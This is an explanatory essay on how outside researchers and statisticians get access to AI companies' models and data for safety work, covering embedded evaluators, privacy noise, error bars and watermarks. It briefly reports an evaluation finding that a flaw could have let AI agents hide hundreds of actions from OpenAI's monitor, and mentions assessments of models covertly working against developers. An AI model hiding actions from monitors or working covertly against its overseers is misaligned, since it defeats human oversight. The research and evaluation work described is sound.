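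AI scientists may also have different reasons for accepting secrecy. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" than those who preferred academia. They cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to the finished product. Access probably matters more in AI. A safety researcher may care deeply about openness and still give up publications to join a company, because that gives them access to its models. Anyone who compared only publication and pay would mistake this choice for indifference to publishing.

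People now worry that universities will lose too many AI researchers to companies. Governments have sometimes wanted more scientists to make this move. Merrick describes a series of British official reports on how to draw the ablest young scientists out of universities and into industry. Joint projects can add to the movement. After a year of shared work, a company knows how good a statistician's student is, and the student has seen what the company is like. If the company hires the student, it gains someone who understands the university's methods, but the statistician may lose the person who wrote the code.

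Scientists who move to industry may also differ from those who stay in universities. Merrick reviews interviews that Steven Box and Stephen Cotgrove conducted at ten chemical and pharmaceutical companies. Box and Cotgrove argued that scientists and employers select each other, so people strongly committed to open science tend not to enter industry. Some did enter and ended up in development work, where they were unhappy with the company's policies on publications and patents. If AI companies select in the same way, university researchers will increasingly be people who insist on publishing, and they will find it harder to agree terms with company colleagues who have already accepted secrecy.

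There is less evidence about how free safety staff at AI companies feel. Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through a conference on safe and ethical AI. About 71 per cent of those surveyed worked in academia, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. A manager at a non-profit objected to the belief that AI companies must know best because they employ the best scientists, when those companies profit from making their models look robust. A student described prejudice among safety researchers who think that little good work comes from traditional academia. A company scientist may have to overcome both kinds of mistrust before a project can start. But these interviews cannot show how often managers block a safety project or change its conclusions. To find out, someone would have to ask current and former staff about the projects they proposed but could not carry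 out.

### An advocate inside the company, or an employee

Academics and company managers have long given different accounts of industrial science. *The Scientific Life*, a London Review of Books review of Steven Shapin's history of the profession, describes his contrast between academic commentators' "view from the tower" and the managers' view. Both groups have a stake in their accounts, since academics may want to believe that university science is purer and managers need to recruit.

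Some evidence supports seeing the company scientist as an advocate for openness. In a study of five industrial laboratories, also cited in Merrick's review, M. Abrahamson found that scientists wanted less autonomy over time while managers granted more. In an AI company, a scientist who has published several papers without causing harm may find it easier to get approval for the next. Simon Marcson, who studied the central research laboratory of a large electronics firm, also saw both sides adapt, but concluded that the laboratory changed its scientists more than they changed it.

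The view that the company sets the agenda has firmer support. King and Persily say that researchers inside companies can influence products used by millions of people, but can work only on projects that the company considers a high priority. Merton expected most intellectuals in large bureaucracies to become technicians, who leave the goals to policymakers and advise on the means. A safety scientist in that position might carefully measure a model's dangerous answers without ever asking whether the company should have released it.

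Barnes's graduates accepted the company's choice of project but defended their technical judgement, and many AI safety scientists may do the same. If so, they could readily help a statistician who wants an honest estimate, but could do much less for one whose question the company does not want to ask. A statistician who suspects that a company released a model too early will probably have to raise the question herself and look for an answer without the company's data.

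## How outside researchers get access to models and data

A statistician can test anything a company sells without the company's help. Each further kind of access the company grants lets her answer questions she could not before, but also gives the company more to lose.

### From the public chatbot to a desk in the building

Anyone can open a public chatbot, type in dangerous requests and count the dangerous answers. The company risks little except bad publicity. The count reflects what users receive, because it includes the effect of the filters and hidden instructions around the model. But it goes out of date quickly, since the company can change the model, filters or instructions at any time. Someone who types by hand will also struggle to collect more than a few hundred answers.

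API access makes larger experiments possible. Any customer can buy it, and companies sometimes give researchers credits for it. A statistician could send the same 1,000 requests in English and in Welsh and compare the refusals pair by pair, which is usually more precise than comparing two unrelated sets of requests. The company risks giving harmful answers to customers who want to use them, and competitors may train their own models on the outputs.

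Researchers who can see a model's output probabilities may be able to measure the risk of dangerous answers that are too rare to count. Suppose a dangerous instruction is 20 words long, and the model gives each word a probability of one half after the words before it. The model will write that exact instruction about once in a million answers. A researcher would need to collect about three million answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once, but can calculate its probability by multiplying the 20 word probabilities. The real danger is greater because the model can word the same instruction in many ways. Anyone can get word probabilities from an open-weight model. Companies that offer them for closed models usually supply them only for the few most likely words at each step, which may not include the dangerous one.

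Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Researchers can use it to test whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only taught the model to refuse. For example, they could train copies of a model on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples and plot how the share of dangerous answers rises. A criminal could use the same method to make a model dangerous, so a company that sells fine-tuning has good reason to screen its customers' training data.

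Researchers can fine-tune open-weight models without anyone's permission, but as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release*, releasing a model does not make it usable for people who can't afford to run it. They estimate that running the largest Llama 3.1 model took at least eight processors costing about $25,000 each, even at reduced precision. Full fine-tuning took 3.25 terabytes of memory, which works out at 41 such processors, or just over $1 million. Researchers can cut these costs by renting processors, adjusting only a small part of the model or choosing a smaller one, though a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

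Access to a model without its safeguards helps a researcher measure how much each safeguard reduces dangerous answers. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 2 per cent of dangerous requests, and a separate filter stops 95 per cent of those answers. A researcher who sends 1,000 dangerous requests to the public product will see about one dangerous answer. With the filter off, she will see about 20 and can test the filter on each one. To measure the effect of safety training, she also needs a version of the model that never had it.

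Companies give very few outsiders access to models without their usual safeguards, because a leaked copy would be more dangerous than the product. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models in 2025 with some external safeguards switched off. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that both companies gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. OpenAI also gave a "railfree" version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text it produces before answering. But METR (2026) published its results under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications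 and legal staff to approve the post.

Companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. A researcher who tests a series of them can estimate when a behaviour appeared and compare the model just before and after a change in training. Researchers can also search the training data for the questions in a safety test. If the questions are there, the model's refusals on that test may be a poor guide to how it will respond to new requests. Checkpoints and training data could both help a competitor copy the company's methods.

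OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named the organisations it had worked with on these tests, including tests of its o3 model. They were the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, none of which is a university.

An evaluator who works on site at a company can ask how it arrived at its published numbers. If the company reports that a model passed a safety test, the evaluator may be able to find out how many times staff ran the test and what they changed between runs, which access to the finished model would not reveal. The company in turn has to trust the evaluator not to share its secrets with a rival.

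Researchers with more access to a company's models do not always get more access to data about its users. METR's team at Anthropic has nearly the same access as an employee but cannot see customer data. Researchers at Stanford have studied summaries of Claude users' conversations without having access to the company's systems.

### Social Science One: two groups of academics

Social Science One, King and Persily's project with Facebook, began in 2018, days after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an academic had sold Facebook users' data to a company. The project gives one group of academics full access to Facebook's data and a different group the freedom to publish.

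A small group of senior academics signs confidentiality agreements. They can see the data, question the company's staff and learn about its systems, but they cannot publish from what they see unless the company approves, and they cannot apply for the project's grants. They decide which research questions the data could answer, then invite proposals from other academics. The winners receive a narrower set of data and can publish without the company's permission.

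King and Persily call the senior academics a trusted third party because other researchers rely on them to vouch for data that nobody else can trace to its source. The academics must also tell the public, without asking the company's permission, if it withholds information they need. This duty gives the company a reason to cooperate, although publicity is the only penalty the academics can impose.

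Facebook agreed on the broad subject of Social Science One, the effect of social media on democracy and elections, and helped choose its first co-chairs, but had no role in choosing reviewers or winning proposals. Eight foundations with differing political views pooled their money so that no single foundation paid for any study. Social Science One also negotiated a standard data agreement so that each university didn't have to negotiate from scratch with Facebook's lawyers.

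The senior academics made the final decisions because they might know that a proposal touched on a secret lawsuit or an unreleased product. They could reject it without saying why. This protected the company's secrets, but a rejected applicant could not easily tell whether the proposal was weak or inconvenient for the company.

In August 2019, more than a year after the project began, King and Persily were still making the datasets available. By then they had recruited more than 80 academics and set up separate scientific and ethical reviews of each proposal.

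The design also depends on how well a few academics can inspect a company's records. Suppose a company's engineers prepare a file of chatbot conversations and accidentally leave out the ones users later deleted. If users often delete dangerous conversations, every study of the file will make the chatbot look safer than it is. The senior academics have the right to ask about this, but they may not think to. They would do better to check the file against a sample of the original records than to rely on the engineers' description of it.

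Not every dataset needs so much machinery. Levi and Rajala (2020), in *Alternatives to Social Science One*, argue that the model suits sensitive records about individuals, particularly when a company fears for its reputation. They describe three other approaches:

- Administrative Data Research Facilities store government and company data securely and check whether a research question is valid. They suit companies that do not need close control over the questions.
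- Data Collaboratives at GovLab design a separate arrangement for each dataset, which requires more work from the company.
- The Tech Data for Social Good Initiative makes aggregate or archived data available to all academics. The company releases only what it is comfortable for anyone to see.

Levi and Rajala were working on the last of these approaches, and they accept that all of them were too new for anyone to know which would succeed. Their strongest point is that researchers should not put off using part of a company's data while they negotiate for the rest. Partial data could help an AI researcher who wants to know what people ask a chatbot about. It would be less useful for estimating how often the chatbot gives dangerous help, because the company would probably leave out the conversations that mattered most.

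### Adding noise to protect privacy

Even a table of totals can reveal private information about someone. If a company publishes the number of users in a small town who asked about a rare disease, and the number rises by one after a new resident arrives, a neighbour may guess who asked. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding random noise to the published figures. King and Persily saw it as a promising way to let academics study patterns in Facebook's data without learning about individuals.

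A method is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing any one person's record makes no possible result more than e^ε times as likely. When ε is 0.5, that factor is about 1.65. A reader can therefore learn only a limited amount from any figure the company publishes about whether a particular person's record was in the dataset. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

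The usual noise for a count comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a scale of 1/ε, here 2. Its standard deviation is √2 times the scale, or about 2.8. About 95 per cent of the time, the noise moves the count by no more than six.

A true count of 10,000 will therefore usually appear as between 9,994 and 10,006, which is close enough for almost any purpose, but a true count of 10 will usually appear as between 4 and 16. If the conversations are a sample, sampling gives a count of 10 a standard deviation of about 3.2, and the noise adds almost as much uncertainty. For a count of 10,000, sampling gives a standard deviation of 100, and the noise adds very little.

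The difficulty grows with the number of counts published, because each one uses up some privacy. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up. To publish 100 counts about the same people with a total ε of 0.5, the company has to give each count an ε of 0.005, which raises the standard deviation of the noise to about 283. With that much noise, a count of 10,000 is still accurate to within a few per cent, but a count of 10 is useless.

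The company must also decide whether to protect individual conversations or people. If one person can contribute up to 20 conversations to a count, removing that person can change the count by as much as 20. Protecting the person then takes 20 times as much noise as protecting a single conversation.

Dangerous answers are usually rare, so this noise most distorts the counts that interest safety researchers. Researchers who ignore the noise in further analysis can also reach wrong conclusions. For example, noise in a measure of how much people use a chatbot tends to make its relationship with anything else look weaker than it is. King and Persily noted that researchers were still working out these consequences. Statisticians can at least allow for the noise if the company publishes its type and amount.

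### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators as outsiders who work within an AI company with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch models during training, speak to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. They both see confidential material and publish conclusions, roles that Social Science One gave to separate people, but the company keeps some power over what they publish. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

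OpenAI ran a small pilot of outside access in the summer of 2026. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers worked on site, accompanied by OpenAI staff, and used company devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor.

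OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The company could redact that summary, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal what it removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The pilot is good evidence that evaluators with inside access can find serious faults in about three weeks, but it gave outsiders little way to judge how serious the remaining faults were.

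Anthropic announced a larger arrangement in October. It argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can instead see the evidence and give the public their reasoned conclusions. OpenAI announced its own arrangement with four organisations in November. The table shows the terms for the main evaluators at each company.

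| Company and evaluator | What the evaluator examines | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow review | SecureBio needs approval to publish |
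| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can request redactions |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Checkpoints and records from that run | One training run at first |
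| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected unreleased models and test results | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Goodfire's researchers and software inside OpenAI | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access at Anthropic. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much more access. Outsiders usually give up freedom to publish in return for access, but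 Anthropic apparently gives more of both to evaluators it trusts.

Redactions limited what METR could publish about its earlier work at Anthropic, which it did under a separate agreement. METR spent about 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was allowed to disclose the removal, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

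Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable safety concern, but it coincides with the company's commercial interest, and an outsider cannot tell which of the two led to a particular redaction.

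METR could still disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from that review too, so its publication is better evidence of METR's independence than a promise in a contract.

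OpenAI's terms drew more criticism, partly because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Evaluators can use some of the same resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that they cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. She adds that staff help evaluators find their blind spots, which is harder when the company decides whom they may interview. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

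A statistician would consider interviews with staff chosen by the company a biased sample. If an employee told Apollo that colleagues had rerun a failed safety test until the model passed, Apollo's publication terms would allow it to publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers may not learn what was left out.

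Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve individual members of the assessors' teams and has set different terms for each organisation. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment was narrower than the one METR proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but observed that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

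### What a university can get

None of the embedded evaluators in the table is a university. The work would suit few academics, since it takes months on site, where their students could not easily join them. A statistician could perhaps take leave to work for METR or Apollo, but would then publish under that organisation's agreement with the company.

Universities have had more success with data about users. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let research groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Each group chose its own questions and received results from a sample of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public, independent studies by outsiders using an AI company's usage data.

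The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of advice a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation in the sample. Software grouped similar answers into clusters and dropped any cluster that contained too few conversations or accounts. The researchers received descriptions of the remaining clusters and the number of conversations in each, but never saw the conversations themselves. Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, confidential information, research accuracy and material that might help people break its rules, so the groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. They had more freedom to publish than SecureBio but much less access than METR's embedded team.

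Stanford's group found that over half the conversations involved people handing consequential work to Claude. With 250,000 conversations, the sampling error on that share is at most about 0.2 percentage points. The error from Claude mislabeling conversations could be far larger, and nobody can read the conversations to measure it. Anthropic warned its partners that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one. Anthropic also removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading clusters.

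The problem would be worse for rare dangers. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous help, so a sample of 250,000 includes 25. If Claude finds all 25 but also mislabels one in every thousand harmless conversations as dangerous, it will add about 250 false cases, and the reported rate will be about 11 times the true one. A statistician could correct this if she knew Claude's error rate, but to estimate that rate she would need somebody to check a sample of the labels.

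The outside researchers could not refine their questions over several weeks, as Anthropic's own researchers usually do, because each new set of results needed another privacy review. They practised instead on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations where they could check the labels themselves. But WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it failed on the real data.

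Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes further limits that matter for safety research. The samples excluded customers on business plans and those using the API. Anthropic also altered or removed clusters that described how users got round its safeguards. These made up only 1.9 per cent of the clusters in the Stanford study, covering 4.28 per cent of conversations, but they would be among the most useful to someone studying how safeguards fail.

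Dropping small clusters does not give the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy. Anthropic's example is a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70 per cent show low frustration and 29 per cent medium. Even if the company hides the remaining category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic does not count this as a breach unless it reveals something about an identifiable person. It gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the released clusters. The team identified none, though it linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software.

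Anthropic chose groups it already knew and trusted, which is understandable for a pilot but leaves out statisticians without contacts at the company. Anthropic also paid to run the studies. It has since invited other researchers to register their interest, but has not decided how far to expand the pilot, which it found slow and expensive. Statisticians who missed the pilot can still reanalyse the released clusters, which are available to everyone.

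### Legal protection for uninvited testers

Companies' terms generally forbid customers to bypass safeguards, but a researcher who tests a safeguard often has to try. Unlike an invited evaluator, a researcher with only a customer account risks having the company close it halfway through a study, and she may also fear a lawsuit. A successful appeal may come too late to save an experiment that compares several models in the same week.

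Some researchers have therefore proposed a safe harbour for good-faith testing, similar to the rules that many software companies publish for people who report security flaws. A company would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who avoid harming anyone, respect users' privacy and report dangerous flaws before publishing them. It would also need a way to stop its automatic systems from closing these researchers' accounts, because a closure could end an experiment even if the researcher were safe from a lawsuit.

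The main objection is that criminals could claim to be researchers. A company could ask researchers to register their accounts and plans in advance, but it would then know which accounts were theirs and could treat them differently. A university or another independent body could hold the list instead, and confirm a researcher's identity only if the company planned to suspend her account.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, and the company may withdraw it, so fuller protection would need legislation. The rules would also have to set a deadline for fixing reported flaws, perhaps 90 days, after which the researcher could publish. Without a deadline, a company could keep an embarrassing result secret by saying it was still working on a fix.

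## Statistical methods that university researchers bring

In 2025 seven academics and three researchers from Meta published a long guide for statisticians on language models. They explain how developers build these models, then describe the problems they think statisticians could help solve. Wenlong Ji of Stanford shares first authorship with Weizhe Yuan of New York University and Meta. The corresponding authors are Weijie Su of the University of Pennsylvania, Linjun Zhang of Rutgers and Jing Xu of Meta.

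Ji and colleagues see a large gap between the statistical ideas behind language models and methods that suit the way these models work. For example, researchers often measure a model's uncertainty by how widely it spreads its probability over the possible next words. This can mislead, because a model may split its probability between "Paris" and "the French capital" when either would be right, or put almost all of it on a wrong date. They describe newer measures that compare the meanings of whole answers, and warn that attackers can manipulate measures of uncertainty.

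The survey also covers watermarks, privacy, copyright, fairness and the inner workings of models. Its authors needed no special access because they were reviewing public research, some of it their own. They give a good deal of space to Su's work on watermarks and Meta's work on models that learn from their own judgements, and their accounts of both are expert but not disinterested.

*The American Statistician* has accepted the survey, and Tian Zheng of Columbia has written a discussion of it, *Probing the Stochastic Machine* (Zheng, 2026). Zheng calls the survey the introduction that statisticians need, then writes mainly about teaching. In one exercise, students repeatedly ask a chatbot for 30 random digits. Any single list may look plausible, but when the students combine their lists, they find that some digits, such as seven, come up too often. Similarly, a model's bias against a group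 of people can be hard to see in one answer but obvious across hundreds. Zheng accepts the survey's main claims, so the discussion extends them but does little to test them.

### Error bars for safety tests

Miller (2024) complains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that AI companies often print the top model's test score in bold without checking whether luck could explain it. He works at Anthropic and takes most of his advice from older sciences with a long history of designing experiments.

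He treats the questions in a test as a sample from a wider population, as NIST did later. The standard error then measures how far the score would typically move with a new set of questions. When a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n.

Suppose model A refuses 90 per cent of 1,000 harmful requests and model B refuses 88 per cent. Their standard errors are 0.95 and 1.03 percentage points. If the two scores came from separate sets of requests, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 0.95² + 1.03², or 1.40 points. The 2-point gap is 1.43 times that error, which statisticians write as z = 1.43. By convention, they call a difference significant only if z is at least 1.96.

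But both models received the same requests, and they probably found many of the same ones difficult. Miller therefore recommends comparing them request by request. If the correlation between their scores is 0.5, the results look roughly like this:

| | B refuses | B complies |
|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | 841 | 59 |
| **A complies** | 39 | 61 |

The models agree on 902 requests, so only the other 98 provide evidence about which is safer. Of those, A refused 59 and B refused 39. The standard error of the difference falls to 0.99 points and z rises to 2.02, so the difference is now significant without any further testing.

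The result is only just significant, however, and the formula relies on a bell-curve approximation. An exact calculation on the 98 requests shows that two equally safe models would produce a split at least this uneven about 5.5 per cent of the time, slightly above the usual 5 per cent limit. A company would be unwise to choose between the models on this evidence alone.

Related questions cause a bigger problem, because people who write safety tests often take one dangerous idea and reword it. If the 1,000 requests are really 100 ideas in ten wordings each, a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so the test provides much less evidence than 1,000 unrelated requests would. If the differences for requests based on the same idea have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error grows by a factor of 1.67 and z falls from 2.02 to 1.21.

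Miller found large effects of this kind when he analysed Anthropic's models. One reading test has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Another test translates the same 250 mathematics problems into several languages, and its correct standard error was nearly twice the naive one. He concludes that Meta's error bars on reading tests for its Llama 3 models are probably too narrow.

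A model's answers to the same question also vary. Testers can reduce this variation by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly ranges evenly from zero to 100% across the questions, Miller calculates that asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. If the answer is a single word, a researcher with access to the model's word probabilities can get the full two-thirds reduction without repeating any questions, which saves money.

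He advises testers not to reduce the variation by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. If the first word of an answer decides whether it is dangerous, and the model picks the dangerous word 40 per cent of the time, then at zero temperature it would always pick the likelier, safe word and appear perfectly safe.

Testers can also work out in advance how many requests they need. By Miller's formula, the comparison of models A and B needs about 1,900 requests to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 2 points. With 1,000 requests, the chance is about 50 per cent, so a company that found no significant difference would have learned very little about whether such a gap exists.

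His formulas work poorly on small tests, which are common for AI agents because each run can be slow and expensive. If an agent behaves safely in all 50 runs, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies no uncertainty, but the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent. With 49 safe runs out of 50, the usual 95 per cent interval for the success rate runs from 94 to 102 per cent, even though no rate can exceed 100. A better choice is the interval that Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, which runs from 89.5 to 99.6 per cent.

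*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) offers evalstats, a tool for small tests, including those that a language model marks. Using a model as the marker introduces errors that no sample size can remove. Ji and colleagues describe models that give higher marks to longer answers, answers in a particular position or answers they wrote themselves. If model A writes longer refusals than model B, it may win for that reason alone, and with thousands of requests the error bar around the misleading result will be tiny.

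Error bars are also reliable only if nobody has tuned the model to the test. In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, Su (2025) compares such tuning to p-hacking, in which scientists try one analysis after another until something looks significant. He suggests that testers choose questions adaptively, concentrating on those that best separate stronger from weaker models. This would make tests cheaper and might make them harder to prepare for.

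Miller's methods need only a score for each question, so a university researcher can apply them to any model with an API. If a company publishes only average scores for an unreleased model, the researcher cannot pair its scores with another model's. Miller asks companies to also publish the correlation between two models' scores, which would let anyone calculate the paired standard error without seeing the questions.

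### A watermark test that outsiders can improve but cannot run

A watermark that makes a model favour half the vocabulary changes the model's writing slightly. While working at OpenAI, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed a way to avoid this. According to Ji and colleagues, the company implemented his scheme internally.

At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to give every word in the vocabulary a number U between 0 and 1. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. If the model gives a word probability P, the software calculates (log U)/P and picks the word with the highest result. Suppose "large" has P = 0.8 and U = 0.5, while "big" has P = 0.2 and U = 0.9. The results are −0.87 and −0.53, so the software picks "big".

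Over many draws it would pick "large" 80 per cent of the time, exactly as the model would without a watermark. Statisticians call such a watermark unbiased. The method is called Gumbel-max, after the probability distribution it uses.

To test an essay, the detector needs the text and the key but not the model. It recalculates U for every word in the essay. A person without the key chooses words without regard to U, so its values will be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The watermarked model tends to choose words with a high U. One common score for each word is −log(1 − U), which averages 1 for human writing. If the model always chose between two equally likely words, the average would be 1.5.

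A person's 200-word text would therefore score about 200, give or take 14, and the model's would score about 300. Fewer than one in a billion human texts of that length would reach 300.

The signal is weaker when one next word is much more likely than the others. In the middle of a famous quotation, the model gives almost all the probability to one word and will write it whatever the value of U, so the average score stays close to 1. Editing also weakens the signal. If a student replaces half of the model's 200 words, the expected score falls to about 250, which roughly one human text in 2,000 would reach. In practice it would fall further, because some of the model's remaining words would no longer follow the words used to compute their numbers.

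Su and four co-authors looked for the score that would miss the fewest watermarked texts at a fixed rate of false accusations. If the tester knows the model's probabilities, a classic theorem shows that the best method is to score each word by how much more likely its U would be with a watermark than without one. When the model chooses between two equally likely words, this amounts to adding up log U. But the tester doesn't know the probabilities, and they change with every word.

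They therefore chose the score that performs best in the worst case across the range of probabilities a model might plausibly have. Ji and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, the resulting test's chance of missing a watermark falls at the fastest possible exponential rate as the text gets longer. The *Annals of Statistics* published the work in 2025. Su and his co-authors have since developed another test, for text that people have edited.

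These results depend on simplified assumptions about how a model spreads its probability among possible next words. Repeated phrases can also make the calculation inaccurate, because the same preceding words produce the same random numbers and the detector counts the same evidence twice. Other researchers have proved that a watermark must distort a model's writing to some degree when such repeats occur.

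Google DeepMind developed its own system, SynthID-Text, for use in products. It uses tournament sampling, in which the software draws several candidate words from the model and uses the secret key to choose between them in knockout rounds. Ji and colleagues consider it one of the more statistical recent designs, but say that many newer watermarks still lack a rigorous analysis. University statisticians could do such an analysis from the published description.

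University researchers can do such work with pen and paper, then check it on an open-weight model using their own key. If OpenAI put Aaronson's watermark into ChatGPT, Su and his co-authors would already have a test for its essays that is optimal under their assumptions. But they could not run the test on any essay, because only someone with OpenAI's key can recalculate U.

A company could give the key to a university, but if the key leaked, people could strip the watermark from machine text or add it to somebody else's writing. Attackers can sometimes learn enough from a model's outputs to do both without a leak. Ji and colleagues mention one design with a signature anybody can verify, which would remove the need to share a secret. Otherwise, an outsider who wants to measure a company's rate of false accusations has to ask the company to run the test. She could send it 10,000 essays she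 knows people wrote and count how many it flags.

### Why language models state falsehoods

Adam Kalai of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech offered a statistical explanation for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently. They published their first paper on it in 2024 and followed it in 2025 with *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, written with two co-authors. According to Su, they show that a calibrated model must hallucinate at least at a certain rate, regardless of its design or the quality of its training data. A model is calibrated, roughly, if things to which it assigns a 20 per cent probability occur 20 per cent of the time.

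The minimum rate comes from a method that the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. The method estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and ten of them are the only ones of their species on her list, the estimated chance that the next bird she sees will belong to an unrecorded species is one in ten.

Suppose that a model's training text mentions the birthdays of little-known people 10,000 times, and 2,000 of those birthdays appear only once. About 20 per cent of the birthdays in new text from the same sources would then be missing from the training text. A calibrated model imitates such text, so about 20 per cent of the birthdays it writes will also be missing from the training text. The model has no way to work out the right dates for these, and with 365 possible days, it will get nearly all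 of them wrong.

The argument works for birthdays because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to add two numbers it has never seen together, so the number of sums that appear once in its training text poorly predicts its arithmetic mistakes. The argument also describes a model that imitates text, whereas a chatbot can look up a birthday or decline to give one.

Calibration is the assumption most open to doubt. Su notes that training models to follow human preferences, as companies do, often leaves them miscalibrated, in which case the minimum rate does not necessarily apply. A chatbot that mentioned only the birthdays it had seen many times would imitate human text less faithfully, but most users would prefer it. The theorem gives good reason to expect falsehoods from a model that has had only its initial training, but it does not prove that a finished product has to state them.

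Su calls the result insightful but says the probability models behind it are highly stylised compared with hallucination in practice. He would like models that follow facts and prompts in sequence, since an early mistake by a chatbot can affect everything it says afterwards.

The way testers score answers can make matters worse. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 20 per cent sure still gains 0.2 points on average by guessing, so a company that trains for high scores will teach its model to guess when it is unsure. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the average score only when the model is more than 75 per cent sure. An AI company can make that change without any new theory, though its models' scores might fall.

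Kalai and Vempala proved their result without access to a proprietary system. Checking its predictions would require the training data, to count the facts that appear only once, and the model's probabilities before its later training. OpenAI has both for its own models, but an academic would have to use an open-weight model whose developers had also released the training data.

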